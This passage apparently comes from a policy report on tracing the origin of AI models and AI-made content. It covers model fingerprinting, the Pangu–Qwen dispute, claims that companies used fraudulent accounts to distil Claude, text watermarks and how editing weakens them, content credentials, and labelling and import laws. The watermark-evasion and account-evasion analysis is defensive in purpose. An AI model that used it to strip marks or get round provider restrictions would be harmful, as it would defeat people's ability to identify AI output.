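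Zeng et al. (2026), in *AWM*, report perfect scores for another method of comparing weights, tested on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models. The comparison takes under 30 seconds on one Nvidia 3090, a consumer graphics card. They describe the risk of false alarms as near zero, but finding none in 90 unrelated pairs is compatible with a true rate as high as 3.3%. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) found that earlier methods can fail to tell models apart in many situations, which is a reason not to rely too much on a perfect score from one set of pairs.

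### Comparing answers

Nikolić and colleagues designed a test for investigators who can only send questions to a suspect model. It has four steps:

1. The tester picks random prompts whose next word is hard to guess. "To be or not to" would be useless, since nearly every model continues with "be".
2. The tester sends the same prompts to the suspect, the possible parent and several unrelated control models, and records the first token of each answer.
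3. For each of the other models, the tester calculates the share of prompts on which it agrees with the suspect.
4. The tester declares a match only if the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with every control model.

Suppose the suspect model agrees with the possible parent on 40% of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 30%. The standard error of the difference is about 1.2 percentage points. Chance could explain a gap of one percentage point, but not this gap of ten, which is about eight standard errors.

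The researchers tested more than 600 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. With 3,000 prompts per model, they found 80–90% of the derived models, and 90–95% of the matches were correct. The largest models had 4 billion weights, so the results may not hold for the much larger models that leading companies sell.

On the more varied of the two collections, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised the share of derived models found from 56% to 77% but lowered the share of matches that were correct from 95% to 92%. Precision fell because a larger sample also picks up weak similarities between models that have no common origin.

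The choice of control models matters even more. With only four controls picked at random from the same collection, fewer than 10% of matches were correct. For example, two unrelated coding models will agree with each other more often than either agrees with a general chatbot, so if all the controls are chatbots, the test will wrongly identify one coding model as derived from the other.

Similar answers are weaker evidence than similar weights that one model was built from another. Zhu and colleagues found that Llama 2's next-word predictions were closer to those of the first Llama, which started from different random weights, than to those of Code Llama, which Meta built from Llama 2.

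Even so, the test did well when other researchers repeated it. *Witness Overlap* (2026) ran it on 160 related and 2,400 unrelated pairs. It identified 146 of the related pairs (91%) and wrongly flagged one unrelated pair. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that produces a list of possible relatives instead of a single verdict. The method looks for a candidate that is unusually similar to the suspect, sets it aside, and repeats the search until no remaining candidate stands out. In a trial with two true relatives among 50 candidates, the lists included both in 96% of cases and averaged 2.1 names.

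### Traces of the training order

Developers usually shuffle their training data, and models memorise text from late in training better than text from early on. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test whether a suspect model was derived from another. The test measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each text in a sample of the original's training data, and correlates the results with the order in which the original was trained on the texts. An unrelated model should not assign higher probabilities to the later texts, even if it was trained on the same data in a different order.

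The correlation is usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a large sample. A correlation of 0.01 is about one standard error with 10,000 texts and ten standard errors with a million.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two model families whose training data is public. The p-value was at most 1 in 100 million for all but six of these versions. The test works best if the suspect model's operator reveals token probabilities, but testers can also estimate them from the model's ordinary answers.

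The tester needs the original model's training data in the order it was used. Many developers keep this information secret to protect themselves from competitors and copyright claims. They can run the test privately, but then outsiders have to trust the result they report. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers disclose the order of only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

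The method can sometimes identify text when nobody knows which model wrote it. One version needs several hundred thousand tokens, far more than most social media accounts post. Another can work with a few hundred, but the developer has to repeat the last phase of training several times with the data reshuffled.

### Marks implanted before release

A developer can mark a model by training it to give a secret answer, such as a random string of eight letters, to a secret question. A tester then needs only to ask the question to check for the mark. An unrelated model that guessed letters at random would have a 1 in 26^8 chance of producing the string, or about 1 in 209 billion. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), which uses a separate program to generate the necessary weight changes, reports a 99.0% success rate for marks in a model with half a billion weights.

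Of the tests described so far, only this one relies on a preventive measure. Kuditipudi and colleagues object that it requires changing the model. Proving a claim in public is also difficult, because a rival can say that the owner found an odd answer by trial and error and called it a mark afterwards. The owner could counter this by depositing a hash of the question and answer with a third party before releasing the model.

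Across these studies, the evidence usually survives ordinary fine-tuning, but extensive retraining or deliberate disguise can weaken it.

### Searching two million models

Suppose that a developer discovers a dangerous flaw in one of its models and searches a site with 2 million models for its descendants, of which there are 100. The test finds 90% of descendants and wrongly flags 0.1% of other models:

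true matches = 100 × 0.9 = 90

false matches = 1,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 2,000

Only 90 of the 2,090 matches, or 4.3%, are genuine. By Bayes' rule, a match multiplies the odds of descent by 0.9 ÷ 0.001 = 900, which is strong evidence. But the odds for a model picked at random were only about 1 to 20,000, so a match raises them to just 1 to 22. If the developer had good reason to suspect a particular company and put the odds at even, the same match would raise the probability of descent to 99.9%.

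The table applies the published results to the same search, on the optimistic assumption that each test would perform as well on 2 million models as it did in its trial.

| Test | What the tester needs | Descendants found | False-alarm rate | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on answers, as repeated in *Witness Overlap* | Answers | 91 | 1 in 2,400 | About 830 |
| Comparison of weights by Zeng et al. | Both models' weights | 100 | Between 0 and 3.3% | Between 0 and 65,000 |
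| Training order, with a p-value of at most 1 in 100 million | Token probabilities and the training order | 85 | 1 in 100 million | Probably none |

The range for Zeng et al. is wide because 90 unrelated pairs are far too few to measure a rate that matters at this scale. The rate for training order comes from the mathematics of shuffling, so it does not depend on how many unrelated models the researchers tested.

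Investigators can also test models' answers first, then compare the weights of only the models flagged. At 30 seconds per pair, one graphics card would need almost two years to compare the weights of all 2 million models with the original's, but only about 17 hours for the 2,090 flagged by the first test. The second test removes more false matches if it makes different mistakes from the first. Comparing weights is a good second test because training on similar data can make two models answer alike, but it does not put similar units in the same positions.

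A match does not show which model came first. Two models that different companies fine-tuned from the same original will match each other, although neither was built from the other.

### Pangu and Qwen

In July 2025, a group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei had published Pangu days earlier as its own work. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), alleges "upcycling", in which a developer turns an ordinary model into one with many specialised parts, called experts, and then continues its training.

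Yoon and colleagues examined four sets of weights in each layer that help determine which earlier words the model uses. They calculated the standard deviation of each set, a measure of how widely the weights are spread, giving four curves from the first layer to the last. The curves for Pangu and Qwen had an average correlation of 0.927, while most pairs among the twelve models compared had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. They also found close similarities in other parts of the two models. The method also linked several models to their known parents, including one that Alibaba had upcycled from a smaller Qwen.

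Huawei's research lab denied the accusation, saying that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). Some commenters considered the standard deviation of the weights too crude a measure to show that two models are related (zhangxinyue, *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model*, 2025). Alibaba had not commented at the time.

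The critics have a point, because each curve has only a few dozen values, one per layer, and neighbouring layers may well have similar values. Two unrelated curves can therefore correlate more easily than two random lists. Within the Qwen family, whose models share training methods and infrastructure, Yoon and colleagues found correlations from 0.4 to 0.9, which they regard as natural variation. If shared methods alone can produce 0.9, Huawei might have reached 0.927 by copying Alibaba's training recipe without using its weights.

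HonestAGI's *LLM Fingerprint* replies that one or two overlaps could be coincidence but that Pangu had too many. This argument would be strong if the overlaps were independent, but a shared recipe could produce several at once. The successful tests on known descendants show that the method can detect descent, but they give little evidence of how often it raises false alarms, and twelve models are too few to establish that rate.

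HonestAGI also pointed to a notice in Huawei's published code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". Huawei said that it followed open-source licences and that using such code was standard practice. The notice is good evidence that Huawei used some of Alibaba's code, but a company can do that and still train its own weights.

The similarity is suspicious but is not proof. The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* notes that HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy survives. Both models' weights are public, so researchers could apply stronger tests. Huawei could also release weights saved early in Pangu's training, which should show no trace of Qwen if training started from random numbers.

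### Missing and mistaken records

Someone who uploads a model to Hugging Face can state its licence and which model it came from, but these entries are the uploader's own claims. Meta's licence for Llama 3 requires products that use the model to display "Built with Meta Llama 3", but a company that hides the model's origin is unlikely to comply.

Some records are wrong although nobody had an obvious motive to falsify them. According to its documentation, Pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model that many researchers use to study training, was trained on data with duplicates removed. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested it and found strong evidence (a p-value of 10^-60) that its developers had used the version with duplicates. Other records probably involve deliberate concealment. zhangxinyue mentions Llama3-V, a model from Stanford that turned out to be a repackaged version of a Chinese one.

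These individual cases don't show how common bad records are. Bad records also make the tests harder to evaluate. Nikolić and colleagues compiled their larger collection automatically and were less sure that the stated parents were correct. If an uploader leaves out a model's true parent and the test identifies it, the researchers will count a correct answer as a false alarm.

### Anthropic's accusation

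Distillation is often legitimate. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three companies had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions. According to a commentary in Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives the same month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' answers.

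AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for about 1% of the total. The figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't check them without its account records.

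Just Security concludes that China's apparent gains in efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone". The number of exchanges with Claude doesn't show how much the companies gained from them. At 1,000 tokens each, the 16 million exchanges would total 16 billion tokens, or about 0.1% of the 13 trillion on which Huawei says it trained Pangu. But a small amount of good data can make a large difference late in training, when developers teach a model to reason or use tools. To measure the effect, someone would have to train the same model with and without Claude's answers.

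### Detecting distillation from customer accounts

A provider can try to stop distillation while the student's developer is still collecting answers. But 16 million exchanges spread over 24,000 accounts come to about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. A limit low enough to stop such accounts would also stop many ordinary customers, so the provider has to find connections between accounts, such as shared payment details or similar questions from many accounts at once.

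Base rates matter here too. Wrongly suspending 0.1% of 10 million honest customers would affect 10,000 people. A provider can reduce this harm by asking flagged customers to verify their identity before it suspends them.

Account records can show that someone collected Claude's answers on a large scale, but that person may have wanted them for a purpose other than training, such as comparing Claude with other models. To show that a developer trained a model on those answers, investigators have to examine the model itself.

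### Testing a suspected student

Comparing weights does not help detect distillation, because a student model normally starts from its own random weights. Zhu and colleagues explicitly count a distilled model as independent of its teacher. Tests for distillation therefore look for signs that the suspect model has learned to write like the teacher.

*Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test for whether a suspect model is the student of another model, the teacher. The suspect and several reference models answer the same questions, and the tester measures the probability the teacher assigns to each answer. If the teacher consistently assigns higher probabilities to the suspect's answers than to the reference models' answers, the suspect may be its student.

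*Poster* (2026), a preliminary study of distillation tests, works in the reverse direction, measuring how well the suspect predicts the teacher's written reasoning. For comparison, the researchers train one set of models on the teacher's answers and another on answers from a different source, then check which set the suspect resembles more. The test requires the suspect's token probabilities for text that the tester supplies, which a hosted service may not reveal.

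*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) compares a suspect model with several possible teachers. With five candidates and 200 questions, each candidate would rank as most similar to the suspect about 40 times by luck. The probability that a particular candidate would rank first at least 60 times by luck is about 1 in 2,000. But one candidate may resemble the suspect more than the others do even if the suspect wasn't distilled from any of them. The method therefore requires the lead to exceed a threshold and two separate sets of questions to point to the same teacher.

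Even a correct result does not show how the suspect model came to learn from the teacher. Its developer may have collected answers through fraudulent accounts, used answers that customers had posted online, or distilled a third model that had itself learned from the teacher. Account records can help to distinguish these explanations, so investigators ideally need them as well as the test result.

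A teacher model's outputs can also carry a mark for student models to learn. *RedAct* (2026) marks the records that AI agents produce as they work through a task. A student trained on the marked records may reproduce the pattern when a tester enters a matching key. The tester also tries the key on a student trained on unmarked records, and tries the marked student with a wrong key and with no key. If the pattern appears in these controls as well, it is not evidence of copying. *RedAct* describes a positive result as "evidence of reuse", not as cryptographic proof of ownership.

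## Labelling text, images and video made by AI

Developers mark a model's outputs mostly so that the public can find out whether AI made a text or picture, though they can also use the marks to catch imitators. They can attach a signed record to the file or hide a pattern in the content itself. A record can hold far more information, but a hidden pattern is harder to lose.

### Content credentials

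The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the standard that Trager and colleagues cited as an example of a preventive measure. Its backers include Adobe, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Goldman (2025). The records, known as content credentials, work with photographs, video, sound and PDF documents. Suppose that a photographer takes a picture with a phone that supports the standard, and a newspaper crops it before publication:

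1. The phone writes statements about the picture, such as when it took it. An AI image generator would state here that it had made the picture.
2. The phone calculates hashes of the picture and of the statements, and signs them. It stores everything inside the picture file as a "manifest".
3. When the newspaper's editing program exports the cropped picture, it adds a new manifest that describes the crop and refers back to the phone's manifest.
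4. A reader's software checks the signatures, recalculates the picture's hash and displays the history.

C2PA recommends adding a manifest only at significant events, such as an export, because signing takes effort and a shorter history is easier to check.

Like any digital signature, a valid manifest shows who vouched for the statements, not whether they are true. According to the explainer site imgkey, the specification leaves it to a separate list to define which signers are trusted. Even a trusted signer can vouch for something misleading. If someone photographs a screen showing an AI-generated scene, the phone will correctly record that it took the photograph. A record that names an AI tool doesn't show that a picture is deceptive either, since the photographer may have used the tool only to remove a speck of dust.

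The record is also easy to lose. When a social media platform compresses an uploaded picture, it writes a new file and may leave out the manifest. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) also lists resizing, format changes and screenshots as causes. The picture still looks the same, but nobody can distinguish it from one that never had a record.

One remedy is to keep a second copy of the manifest elsewhere. According to imgkey, the publisher deposits it in an online registry and links it to the picture through a watermark or a visual fingerprint, a code that changes little when a platform compresses the file. Anyone who finds the stripped picture can then look up its record. But the record describes the original picture, and a watermark that survives compression may also survive a forger's changes to somebody's face, which an exact hash would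 expose. The viewer therefore still has to compare the two pictures.

### Hiding a pattern in the choice of words

Text copied from a chat window has no room for a manifest. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, hid a pattern in the model's choice of words instead:

1. Before the model writes a token, the software hashes the previous token and uses the result to split the vocabulary at random into a green half and a red half.
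2. It slightly raises the scores of the green tokens, so the model picks them more often where several words would do. After "Barack", the model will still write "Obama" even if that name is red.
3. To test a text, a detector that knows the rule recreates the lists and counts the green tokens. It doesn't need access to the model.

Someone who writes without knowing the lists will choose green words about half the time. In a text of 200 words, counting each as one token, we would expect 100 green words, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7.1. If a text contains 130 green words, its score is:

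(130 − 100) ÷ 7.1 ≈ 4.2 standard deviations above chance

Kirchenbauer and colleagues used a threshold of 4, which unmarked text should exceed only about 3 times in 100,000. They tested about 500 marked texts of 200 tokens each. The texts contained 159.5 green tokens on average, and the detector found 98.4% of them. Most of the texts it missed were highly predictable, such as passages the model had memorised from human writers.

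The figure of 3 in 100,000 is accurate only if the scores of unmarked text follow the normal curve. *Flip, Don't Shuffle* (2026) found that they don't follow it exactly, because some combinations of words are common and the rule gives each combination a fixed colour. A text that keeps repeating a green combination can score too high. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each combination only once, but a developer should also measure the false-alarm rate on human writing.

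### SynthID

The green-list method changes the model's probabilities, which can make its writing slightly worse. Google wanted a watermark without this drawback for its chatbot, Gemini. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the result, SynthID-Text, which chooses each token in a knockout tournament.

For a three-round tournament, the software draws eight candidates for the next token according to the model's own probabilities, so a likely token may enter several times. A secret key and the preceding four tokens determine three scores for each candidate, each either 0 or 1. The candidates compete in pairs, and the higher score wins, with the first score used in the first round, the second in the next and the third in the final. The software settles ties at random, and the winner becomes the next token. To test a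 text, a detector with the key averages the scores of its tokens. Unmarked text should average about 0.5, while marked text should score higher.

Each word keeps its original probability when averaged over all possible keys, because the scores are as likely to favour one word as another.

The tournament also shows why predictable text is hard to mark. Suppose that two words each have a 50% chance of coming next. The two candidates in a first-round match will be different words half the time. If they differ, the winner has a score of 1 unless both words scored 0, which gives it a 75% chance of a 1. If they are the same word, the chance is 50%. The winner's average score is therefore:

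0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625

If one word has a 99% chance of coming next, the candidates differ only about 2% of the time, and the average falls to 0.505. A detector using only this round would need more than 600 times as many words to reach the same confidence. More rounds help, but each later round adds less. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30.

To find out whether users noticed the watermark, Google compared ratings of about 20 million Gemini responses, some watermarked and some not. The share of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01% and the share of thumbs-down by 0.02%, both well within the range of chance. People who compared answers to 3,000 questions side by side also showed no significant preference. On a smaller Google model, the watermark slowed writing by 0.57%. Google was testing its own product, but the sample is very large, and the company published the data from the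 side-by-side comparison.

Google extended SynthID to text and video in 2024 (Google DeepMind, *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID*, 2024). The image version changes pixels in ways viewers can't see. It carries less information than a manifest but can survive a screenshot, so OpenAI has used both on its images since May 2026. OpenAI added SynthID to audio in July and began extending its marking to text in the EU in October. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) also names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao and Nvidia as partners.

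Anthropic announced in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) that its future models would watermark their text too. According to Free Press Journal, a secret key determines which word the model uses when several would be equally natural.

### Short texts, edited texts and missing marks

A short text may contain too few words to show a pattern. In the green-list example, 65% of the words were green. A 40-word text with the same share would have 26 green words, while an unmarked text would average 20, and its score would be only 1.9. About 4% of unmarked texts of that length would have at least 26 green words. At 65% green, a text needs about 178 words to reach the threshold of 4. InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026) reports that detection gets much worse below sixty tokens.

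Editing weakens the pattern because each replaced word also changes the lists for the word after it. Suppose that an editor replaces 40 scattered words in the text with 130 green words out of 200. Those 40 words and the 40 that follow them now have only an even chance of being green:

120 × 0.65 + 80 × 0.5 = 118 green words

The score falls from 4.2 to 2.5, although four-fifths of the original words are still there. A more strongly marked text can withstand much more editing. If all 1,000 words of a text are green, Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate that even an editor who knows the lists and changes 200 words in the places that lower the score most would leave a score of 6.3. But a model can only write such a text by never using a red word, which would make its writing worse.

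A high score doesn't prove that an AI system composed the text either. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that human writing may carry the mark if the author used Claude only to proofread, format or translate it. A student who wrote an essay in Spanish and had Claude translate it could therefore get the same result as one who had Claude write the whole essay. Code can also raise false alarms, according to InfoQ, because it is repetitive and leaves little choice of words. Dathathri and colleagues also warn that someone who works out a watermark's pattern may be able to fake it.

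If a detector finds no mark, a machine may still have written the text. OpenAI tells developers that its checking tool may find nothing because the file has lost its marks or came from an older model or another company. People who run an open model on their own computers control how it chooses words and can leave the watermark out. Suppose that AI systems wrote 500 of 1,000 texts, and that a detector finds a mark in 200 of them and in none of the human texts. The other 300 AI texts would be among the 800 without a mark, so a teacher who took a missing mark as proof of human authorship would be wrong about 37.5% of those 800.

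### Whether platforms show the labels

A mark on a video is of little use to viewers if the platform doesn't tell them about it. In 2025, the news site Indicator tested whether platforms do this by posting AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, which had all promised to label such content. It repeated the test in 2026 with files made by Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. The Washington Post ran a much smaller test, and the AI Incident Database has a copy of the write-up.

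| Test | What the testers posted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator, 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 169 labelled (33%); Pinterest did best with 55% |
| Indicator, 2026 | Over 200 images and videos on the same platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 15 of 105 images (14%) |
| Washington Post | One video on eight platforms | Only YouTube disclosed that it was AI-generated, inside the video's description |

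Every platform except Instagram improved between Indicator's two tests, but the results didn't depend only on the platforms. Google had started to attach content credentials more consistently, which gave platforms more to read. Meta apparently attached none to files from its meta.ai tool, although it sits on C2PA's steering committee. Indicator found that the device used for the upload also affected the result.

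For a label to appear, the AI tool has to mark the file, the mark has to survive the upload, and the platform has to read the mark and display the label. If each of the four steps works 80% of the time, viewers will see a label on only 41% of AI content (0.8^4). Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the credentials but sometimes use them only internally. Those platforms could display labels without new technology.

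Indicator and the Post tested platforms only with AI-generated material, so a platform that labelled everything as AI would have scored 100%, and the results don't measure how often platforms wrongly label real photographs.

### Labelling laws in the European Union and California

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026) describes the article's two core duties. Providers of generative AI systems must mark their outputs in a form that software can detect. Deployers, the people and organisations that use these systems, must tell the public when they show a deepfake (a realistic fake of a person or event) or publish certain AI-generated texts on matters of public interest. Amendments in 2026 gave providers of systems already on the market until December 2 to start marking outputs.

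A code of practice explains how to comply. Independent experts drew it up (Munch, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026). The code is voluntary (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026), but the Commission has since confirmed that companies can use it to demonstrate compliance. Google and Anthropic have signed it.

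The code combines signed metadata with a hidden watermark. ComplianceHub, a site on regulation, argues that a company that added only metadata might comply when its system makes a file, but viewers might have nothing to check after the file has passed through a social network. The site also considers robust marking of text an unsolved problem. The law requires marks only where they are technically feasible, so regulators will have to decide how much failure to excuse.

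California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day. It covers images, video and audio, but not text, according to National Law Review's *California's Ongoing AI Regulation* (2026). The act was due to start on January 1, 2026, but a 2025 bill, AB 853, postponed it and extended it to platforms and camera makers.

| From | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| August 2, 2026 | Providers mark outputs; deployers disclose deepfakes and certain texts | Rules for AI developers take effect |
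| December 2, 2026 | Providers of systems already on the market must also mark outputs | No change |
| January 1, 2027 | No change | Large platforms detect and disclose provenance records; hosting sites may not knowingly offer AI systems that lack the required labels |
| January 1, 2028 | No change | Makers of new cameras, phones and voice recorders offer a hidden record of origin |

Orrick (2025) explains that California's platform rule applies to social networks, file-sharing and mass messaging services, and search engines with more than 2 million monthly users. The rule directly addresses the failures that Indicator found, whereas neither of Article 50's core duties applies to platforms that only distribute other people's videos. But a platform covered by California's rule only has to look for records that follow a widely adopted standard. If the AI tool never attached such a record, or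 another website removed it, the platform may find nothing to disclose. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, according to AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*.

### Marking AI content or authenticating camera originals

California's camera rule helps photographers prove that a picture came from a camera, whereas the watermarking rules deal with marking what machines generate. Google's Pixel 10 phones already support C2PA records.

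The main advantage is that the people who hold the files want to keep the record. Someone spreading a fake video has good reason to remove an AI mark and may choose a tool that never adds one. A news photographer, by contrast, wants readers to see that her picture is genuine, so she will look for platforms that preserve the record. Timber certification similarly labels the certified wood and relies on honest sellers to keep the certificate.

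But most genuine photographs have no such record. If 5% of them carry one and no fakes do, a missing record multiplies the odds that a picture is genuine by 0.95, which barely changes them. If 90% of genuine photographs carried a record, a missing one would multiply the odds by 0.1. That would be useful evidence, but people would also be quick to distrust a genuine picture from a witness with an old phone, or an old photograph from an archive.

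The two methods can complement each other. A camera record can authenticate a news photograph, and an AI mark can identify a generated picture whose maker did not intend to deceive. A deliberate fake from a model that does not mark its output would still have neither a camera record nor an AI mark.

Privacy advocates worry about both methods. A camera record may show when and where somebody took a picture, which could endanger a person who films police violence. Goldman reported in September 2025 on a study that raised privacy concerns about content credentials. C2PA responds that users can remove individual statements, and the new manifest records the removal. This protects photographers who do so before sharing a picture, but copies already shared keep the full record. In California, makers must let users decide whether to include the hidden record, but it will be on by default, according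 to AGORA's summary, so people who don't know about the setting may reveal more than they intended.

One fear about AI watermarks is that a company could use them to hide a customer's identity in everything the customer writes. According to InfoQ, Claude's watermark does not contain the customer's identity, the prompt or information about the conversation. Dathathri and colleagues describe a more intrusive alternative, in which a company stores every text its model has written and compares suspicious texts with this archive. A watermark makes such an archive unnecessary. But if the company keeps the watermark's key secret, a teacher who wants to check an essay may have to send the student's work to the company.

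## Rules for goods that cannot prove their origin

A missing watermark or camera record has little effect if platforms and viewers treat an unmarked picture like any other. Similarly, the owner of a plank without an FSC label can still sell it as ordinary wood. A government that wants to keep goods of doubtful origin off the market has to choose among three rules for goods without a record.

| Rule | Who has to prove what | What happens to a good without records | Example |
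|---|---|---|---|
| Accept it unless officials show that it is illicit | Officials need evidence against the good | It enters | The American ban of 1930 on goods made with forced labour |
| Refuse it unless the importer proves its origin | The importer needs evidence in its favour | It stays out | The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, once officials suspect a link to Xinjiang |
| Certify the place it comes from | The country has to show that it supervises its companies | It enters if officials accept that it comes from a certified country | International aviation safety |

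### Who loses when evidence is missing

Suppose that 100 shipments arrive, 90 lawful and 10 illicit, and that records show whether a shipment is lawful for 60% of each kind. If officials have to prove that a shipment is illicit, they stop 6 illicit shipments and admit the other 4 along with all 90 lawful ones. If importers have to prove that a shipment is lawful, officials stop all 10 illicit shipments, 4 more than under the first rule, but they also stop 36 lawful ones whose owners lack the documents.

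However, the rule also affects how many records exist. When officials bear the burden of proof, a seller with something to hide can only lose by keeping detailed records. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in AI, where a company that documents its system's weaknesses gives regulators and opposing lawyers a guide to them, while a competitor that discloses little avoids the risk. When importers bear the burden, they have a reason to pay for good records. If 95% of the 90 lawful shipments then have them, officials applying the second rule turn away only 4 or 5.

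The United States has tried both rules on forced labour. The Tariff Act of 1930 banned goods made with it, but the government hardly enforced the ban until Congress removed legal obstacles in 2015, according to *Assessing the Impact of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act*, a largely favourable review by CSIS, a Washington think tank. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) still needs reasonable suspicion to order its officers to hold a class of goods under the 1930 law. It issued two such orders in 2024, five in 2025 and four in the first half of 2026 (McAllister, Akers and colleagues, *New Compliance Tools*, 2026).

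### The presumption against goods from Xinjiang

The Chinese government runs large labour programmes for Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang, and auditors cannot interview the workers freely. The US Congress therefore reversed the burden of proof. Since June 21, 2022, the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act (UFLPA) has presumed that any good produced "wholly or in part" in Xinjiang, or by a company on a US government list, was made with forced labour (USTR, *Forced Labor Enforcement Task Force Release of the 2025 Update*, 2025). The list had 144 entries after three years.

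The act does not make every importer prove where its goods came from, because CBP must first suspect a link to Xinjiang or a listed company. Under guidance from June 2026, the importer then has 30 days to respond and can choose between two arguments:

- The goods have no such link, so the act does not apply to them.
- The goods have a link, but nobody used forced labour to make them.

The second argument is much harder to win. Steptoe's *Understanding the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act and What Comes Next* lists the conditions: the importer must have followed the government's guidance on checking suppliers, answered every CBP question in full, and shown by "clear and convincing evidence" that the goods are free of forced labour. Courts usually take this phrase to mean "highly probable", according to Global ELR's *US House of Representatives Passes Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act* (2021).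 CBP must also publish a report on each exception it grants, which may make it reluctant to grant any.

The words "wholly or in part" make mixing very risky. If a mill spins 99 tonnes of American cotton with 1 tonne from Xinjiang, mass balance would let it sell 99% of the yarn as American. Under the act, all of the yarn is suspect, just as one stolen coin taints a whole bitcoin transaction under the poison rule. The US government has told importers to avoid such mixtures, according to MLex's *Be wary of murky supply chains, third-country manufacturing, US tells importers*. CBP has also opened three laboratories that use isotopes to check claims of origin, although a 1% share of Xinjiang cotton might be too small to detect.

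### What the presumption has achieved and what it costs

Detentions are a poor measure of the act's success, partly because the published counts disagree. Troutman Pepper Locke's *High-Voltage Enforcement* (2026) counts just over 18,000 detained shipments from June 2022 to early 2026, worth about $3.81 billion. But McAllister and colleagues report 17,651 detentions between October 2024 and April 2026 alone. CBP may have changed how it counts, since GHY's *CBP Revamps Forced Labor Website and Updates UFLPA Dashboard* says the revised statistics count individual import transactions.

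Changes in trade are more informative. CBP began detaining vinyl flooring in March 2023, and imports fell 48% year on year as companies looked for other suppliers. Xinjiang's share of global capacity to make polysilicon for solar panels fell from about 41% in 2021 to 24.8% in 2025. CSIS also cites BBC tests that found Chinese tomatoes in "Italian" purée sold in Britain and the European Union, but none in purée sold in the United States. CSIS does not say how many packages the BBC tested, and tariffs, subsidies and other factors also affect trade. Still, all three industries changed as one would expect if the law worked.

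Much of the output has gone elsewhere. The leading Chinese solar manufacturers set up separate production lines for the American market, which counts as segregation under ISO 22095. In a 2023 survey by the accounting firm KPMG, 45% of companies with a stopped shipment said they had re-exported it. Chinese agencies reported about 3 million labour transfers in 2023, more than in 2022. The act therefore seems to keep many suspect goods out of the United States, but there is little evidence that it has reduced forced labour.

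Enforcement has also been uneven. CBP stopped only 14 shipments in July 2025, and importers who expect few checks have less reason to trace their suppliers.

Congress gave CBP about $99 million for enforcement in the 2022 fiscal year. Importers pay for storage while CBP holds their goods, sometimes for months. They also pay for documents that trace the product back to its raw materials. McAllister and colleagues warn that missing documents from a single supplier can cause a request for an exception to fail. If a product has 20 suppliers and each has a 95% chance of providing complete documents, the importer has only a 36% chance of getting complete documents from all of them (0.95^20).

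Canada and Mexico also ban goods made with forced labour, and a European Union ban is due to apply in 2027. The European Commission's guidance puts less weight on documents for each shipment and more on whether a company has a sound system for finding abuses, according to Steptoe's *Human Rights Due Diligence vs Documentary Compliance*. This approach may be easier on an honest company that has lost an invoice, but a good system on paper does not show where a particular shipment came from.

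### Certifying countries instead of goods

Trager and colleagues would certify states rather than goods or companies. Their model is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency that audits how well each state supervises aviation and publishes the results. ICAO cannot ground an airline, but the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if it finds that the country's supervision falls short of ICAO standards.

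The proposed International AI Organization (IAIO) would work in a similar way:

1. States agree on minimum standards. They might, for example, require licences for developers of large models and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips.
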